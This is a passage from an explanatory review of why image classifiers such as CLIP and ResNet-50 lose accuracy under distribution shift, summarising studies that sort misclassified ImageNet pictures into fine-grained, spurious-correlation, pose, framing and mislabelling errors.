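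Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close similarity between training and test pictures can't be the main explanation. Deleting a large part of the collection in order of similarity to the test pictures lowered accuracy much more than deleting pictures at random. So CLIP depends on pictures that broadly resemble the test pictures, but not on a small number of very close matches.

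The method has two limits. It measures similarity with a CLIP network, which may miss resemblances that matter for another network. More importantly, it deletes only the sketches that most resemble the test pictures, so CLIP could still learn what drawings look like from the rest and combine that with what it learned about lighthouses from photographs.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) varies the style of training pictures by mixing natural photographs and renditions in different proportions. A few renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of extra photographs did. The more photographs a network was trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, though the benefit soon levelled off. Networks seem to learn much of what they need for renditions from photographs,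 but they need some renditions to make use of it.

### Broken links or covered cases

Varied training data could help in two ways. Photographs of sea turtles on beaches weaken the link between turtles and water, so a network has less reason to use water. Drawings of sea turtles in the sea leave that link intact but teach the network what a drawn turtle looks like. Either addition could raise accuracy on an OoD test, depending on what the test contains, but only the beach photographs reduce reliance on a spurious feature.

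For renditions, most of the evidence favours coverage as the explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled pictures from the larger ImageNet reduced its error on renditions from 63.9% to only 62.8%. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures reduced its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has many paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues say they can't tell whether ImageNet-R is a shift for that network without examining the Instagram pictures.

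Direct measures of spurious cues also suggest that varied training data doesn't improve accuracy on renditions mainly by breaking the links between objects and backgrounds. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet made networks less reliant on spurious cues in the test by Neuhaus and colleagues, but it hardly improved accuracy on renditions. SWAG, the transformer pretrained on Instagram pictures, had a large background gap but lost little accuracy on renditions. If breaking those links were the main reason for the improvement, the results should have been the other way round. These networks also differ in other ways, and the background gap covers only one cue, so breaking the links could still make a smaller contribution.

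CLIP loses half as much accuracy as usual on ImageNet-V2. Broader coverage of image styles can't explain this, because ImageNet-V2 contains the same kind of photograph as ImageNet. CLIP's training pictures may show each object in more settings and from more angles, which would both weaken spurious links and make the core features easier to recognise. Alternatively, networks trained on ImageNet may gain a little accuracy on its validation set from near-duplicates of their training pictures, an advantage they lose on ImageNet-V2 and that CLIP never had.

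To separate the two mechanisms, researchers could add either photographs with shuffled backgrounds or renditions with the usual backgrounds to the same set of photographs. They would then measure both the background gap and accuracy on renditions. The studies here vary the source or style of the pictures, which affects both mechanisms at once. They also use networks from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how far the image models of 2025 and 2026 depart from the baseline, or whether tests built around ImageNet still differ from those models' training data.

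## Counts of what goes wrong in misclassified images

Several groups have examined individual misclassified images and sorted the errors by what seems to have gone wrong, which comparing the overall accuracy of many networks can't show. Their counts come closest to measuring what share of all errors spurious features cause, although most of the counts concern ImageNet's own validation images.

### Labels for what is unusual in a picture

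Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators describe how each of the 50,000 validation pictures differs from typical pictures of its class. The typical pictures were the three that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators could tick any of 16 factors, such as pose, background or texture, and wrote a short explanation. The team used the explanation to choose one main factor per picture, then calculated

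error ratio = a model's error rate on pictures with that main factor ÷ its overall error rate.

The table shows how common some of the factors are and how most of the models did on them. A ratio of 2 means that the model errs twice as often on pictures with that factor as it does on average.

| Main difference from typical pictures | Pictures | Most models |
|---|---|---|
| Pose or position | 15,031 | Do well |
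| Background | 14,743 | Do well |
| Colour | 6,138 | Do well |
| Pattern, such as stripes | 5,938 | Do well |
| Shape | 675 | Struggle |
| Subcategory, such as another breed | 586 | Struggle |
| Texture, such as a shorn sheep | 283 | Struggle |
| Another object in the way | 80 | Struggle |
| Several prominent objects | 41 | Struggle |

The pattern was much the same across architectures and training methods, and techniques meant to improve robustness hardly changed it. Larger training sets raised accuracy on all the factors.

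A factor's share of a model's errors is its error ratio times its share of the images. A vision transformer's highest ratios ranged from 2.02 to 2.11. The five difficult factors in the table cover only 3.3% of the images, so they account for at most about 7% of that model's errors. ResNet-50 had a ratio of about 2.5 for texture, but images with unusual texture still make up only about 1.4% of its errors.

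Unusual backgrounds are far more common, at 29% of the pictures, but models did well on them. This is weak evidence against backgrounds as a major cause of errors on ImageNet itself, because the annotators marked any difference from three typical pictures. A cow on a different-looking meadow could count as having an unusual background even though the grass is still there.

Wrong labels may also contribute to the high ratios for texture and subcategory. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's original labels are least accurate on the same factors that models struggle with.

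### An expert panel's count

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every mistake made by ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters and 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 validation images that earlier researchers had given more than one acceptable label where needed. ViT-3B gave an unlisted label for 676 of them. In 298 of these cases, a panel of five judged the model's answer correct or debatable, or found a fault in the original label. They sorted the other 378 into four categories.

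- In a fine-grained error, the network confuses two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.
- In an out-of-vocabulary error, the picture shows something that isn't an ImageNet class, and the network names a similar class. It called a chinchilla a hamster, for example.
- In a spurious correlation, the network names an object that isn't plausibly there, perhaps because of the surroundings, or one that is not similar to the true object in kind or appearance.
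- In a non-prototypical error, the object is an unusual example of its class and resembles the class that the network names.

The panel did the same with a sample of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNet-V2 and with Greedy Soups, a more accurate model that averages the weights of several networks.

| Category | ViT-3B on ImageNet (378 errors) | ViT-3B on ImageNet-V2 (53 errors) | Greedy Soups on ImageNet (249 errors) |
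|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 64.0% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 14.3% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| Non-prototypical | 7.9% | 9.4% | 7.6% |

The differences between the columns are not statistically significant. Greedy Soups, the better model, corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but made 170 new ones, so it did not simply eliminate one kind of error.

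The ImageNet-V2 column is relevant to why accuracy falls under a distribution shift. If spurious cues cause the same share of errors on both test sets, they caused about one in seven of the extra errors on ImageNet-V2. But the 15.1% figure comes from only 8 of 53 pictures, so the true share could be between about 8% and 27%.

The panel's spurious category is also broad, since it includes any answer that is unlike the true object, whether or not a misleading cue was responsible. For some of these errors, the panel looked for the ten most similar training pictures. In one case, ViT-3B answered "dishwasher", and eight of those pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. In another, it mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel, and all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. These look like real learned associations, but resemblance to training pictures doesn't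 prove that the cue caused the answer.

### Sorting errors automatically

A panel can't review hundreds of models, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts errors into the panel's categories and applied it to 962 models. The program checks possible explanations from the least to the most serious and stops at the first that fits.

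1. It accepts an answer that names another object in the picture, or a class that includes the true one.
2. It calls an error fine-grained if the answer and a true label belong to the same one of 161 groups of similar classes.
3. It looks for objects outside ImageNet's vocabulary by comparing the picture with similar training pictures.
4. It uses the panel's own list of non-prototypical pictures.
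5. It calls an error spurious if the answer and a true label form one of 1,019 pairs of classes that often appear together in other pictures. Skis and ski masks are such a pair, so "ski" is a spurious answer for a picture of a ski mask without skis.
6. It counts whatever remains as an unexplained failure.

Fine-grained confusions account for up to 88% of the errors on animals and other organisms and up to 50% of those on manufactured objects. Spurious correlations are the second-largest cause of the best models' errors on manufactured objects, accounting for up to 15% of them. Their share is much smaller for organisms.

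As models became more accurate, the share of errors attributed to spurious features rose for manufactured objects and stayed roughly constant for organisms, while the share of unexplained errors fell quickly. A rising share doesn't necessarily mean more errors of that kind. For example, if a better network cuts total errors from 1,000 to 400 and spurious errors from 80 to 60, the spurious share rises from 8% to 15%.

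Peychev and colleagues compared their program with the panel on ViT-3B's 378 errors.

| Category | Panel | Program | Same pictures in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 224 | 192 |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 54 | 49 | 20 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 31 | 7 |
| Unexplained | – | 62 | – |

The program and the panel agree on 73% of the errors that the program could explain, mainly because they agree on fine-grained confusions. Of the 52 errors that the panel called spurious, the program agreed on only 7, put 22 in a milder category and left 23 unexplained. The results for Greedy Soups are similar, with agreement on 8 of the panel's 32 spurious errors. So although both methods put the share of spurious errors at around 10%, they are mostly counting different images.

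The program also misses some spurious errors by design. It can recognise a cue only if the cue is itself an ImageNet class, which excludes the bird feeders and graffiti that Neuhaus and colleagues found. It also misses errors that happen because a usual cue is absent.

On ImageNet-A, the program attributed at most 6.2% of errors to spurious correlations, and all its categories together explained at most half of the best models' errors. The low spurious share may be partly due to the method, because each ImageNet-A picture has only one label, which leaves fewer chances to match a pair of classes.

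### Unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested the effect of pose alone by placing 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, recognised 83.2% of the images when the objects appeared in views common in ImageNet. When the team rotated and moved the objects at random, the network's accuracy on the median object was 3.09%. The background was the same plain colour in both tests, so a misleading background can't explain the difference.

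Rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees could make the network misclassify it after classifying it correctly. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4% also fooled a ResNet-50. The network was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

The 3.09% figure does not estimate accuracy on photographs, because photographs rarely show a bus upside down and the random positions also made some objects very small. This explains why pose can be so damaging here but cause little trouble in ImageNet-X, where it mostly covers the ordinary variety of views in the validation set. ObjectNet, which shows household objects deliberately rotated, falls somewhere between the two.

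The front of a bus is a core feature, like the skin of an elephant. If a network recognises buses mainly by their front and misclassifies them from other angles, those errors aren't due to a spurious cue.

### Object size and position

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks fail because the object is badly framed. They made 324 versions of each picture, at 36 scales and nine positions, and counted a picture as solvable if a network classified at least one version correctly. This raised ResNet-50's score from 75.8% to 96.8% on ImageNet, from 36.2% to 76.8% on ObjectNet and from 0.2% to 66.7% on ImageNet-A.

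These gains exaggerate the role of framing, because the network gets 324 attempts at each picture. Guessing 324 different classes would include the right answer for 32.4% of ImageNet pictures and for every picture in ImageNet-A, which has only 200 classes. In a fairer test with a single attempt, enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping it to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, so framing explains part of the failure.

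Cropping also removes the surroundings, as it did in the camera-trap study. The gain could come from a larger object, less clutter or the loss of a misleading background, and the experiment does not distinguish between these. CLIP gained nothing from zooming to the centre, and Taesiri and colleagues suggest it needs some background to recognise an object.

They then collected 10,980 pictures for which a CLIP model had misclassified all 324 versions. The best classifier they tried on this set, EfficientNet-L2, reached 39.0% accuracy. A language model judged that 60.6% of EfficientNet-L2's errors confused unrelated classes and 39.4% confused related ones. The language model saw only the class names, so this split shows how far off the answers were but not why.

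### Wrong and incomplete labels

An image can also count as misclassified because its label is wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to mark every noticeable object in ImageNet's validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes.

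Such pictures make up a much larger share of the apparent errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these annotations to check the pictures that classifiers get wrong. The original label is wrong for 28% of the pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassifies and 61% of those that 66 classifiers all misclassify. Another 26% of the latter group have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object. On ImageNet-V2, a separate human relabelling found wrong labels on 67% of the pictures that all 66 misclassify.

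Some deliberately difficult test sets have more label errors than others. Guo found no correct label for 32% of the pictures that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet. In ImageNet-A, whose makers hand-picked clear pictures, one annotator found that 10% of the labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. Bad labels therefore can't explain why networks do so badly on ImageNet-A.

Bad labels probably don't explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. They lower accuracy on both test sets, so they add to the drop only if they are more common in ImageNet-V2. The panel that reviewed ViT-3B's apparent errors found that 44% of those on ImageNet and 47% of those on ImageNet-V2 were not clear mistakes by the network, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

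The corrected labels are uncertain too. An older relabelling puts the share of wrong labels at 15.7%, and Guo reports that the older and newer corrections agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of pictures. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the older project accepted an original label without human review whenever six models agreed with it. If a picture labelled "hummingbird" showed only a feeder, and all six models predicted "hummingbird" because of the feeder, the wrong label would remain and the models would be counted as correct.

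### Errors that fit several categories

Anyone who sorts errors has to infer the cause from the picture and the wrong answer. Suppose a network labels a sea turtle on a beach as a kind of land turtle. Both the panel and the program would probably call this error fine-grained because the animals look alike, even if the network would have answered correctly without the sand. The tests with noise on loggerhead pictures showed that networks do use such cues for turtles.

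The panel put 78.3% of ViT-3B's errors in the fine-grained and out-of-vocabulary categories. If the surroundings caused one in five of these errors, the spurious share would rise from 13.8% to about 29%. Nobody has measured the real proportion, because that would require changing the surroundings in each picture and running the network again. The program's rule of choosing the mildest explanation also lowers its count of spurious errors, whereas the panel's broad definition of a spurious error raises the panel's count.

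The share of errors attributed to spurious features also depends on which images are tested. On ImageNet's validation set, backgrounds and other cues usually point to the right class, so they should mislead networks less often than on a shifted set. These studies report the share for only two shifted sets, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, and not for ObjectNet or ImageNet-R.

### Counts for vision-language models

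In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) examined whether models that answer questions about pictures contain the information needed for the right answer when they make a mistake. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect an object and its colour, material or shape in a model's internal layers, and tested it on more than 6,000 images. They estimate that the information was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

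This resembles the image classifiers that gave the wrong answer although their earlier layers held enough information to distinguish the birds. The probe does not show what the model used instead of the evidence, which could have been a spurious cue or a tendency of its language component. Both models are also small by 2026 standards.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a category closer to spurious correlation, called prior bias, for answers that fit what such scenes usually contain regardless of what the picture shows. It assigns each failure to the cause whose correction alone would make the answer right. That is the right definition for measuring the share of failures due to each cause, but the causes are assigned by a language model, GPT-4o, which judges what a correction would achieve without making one.
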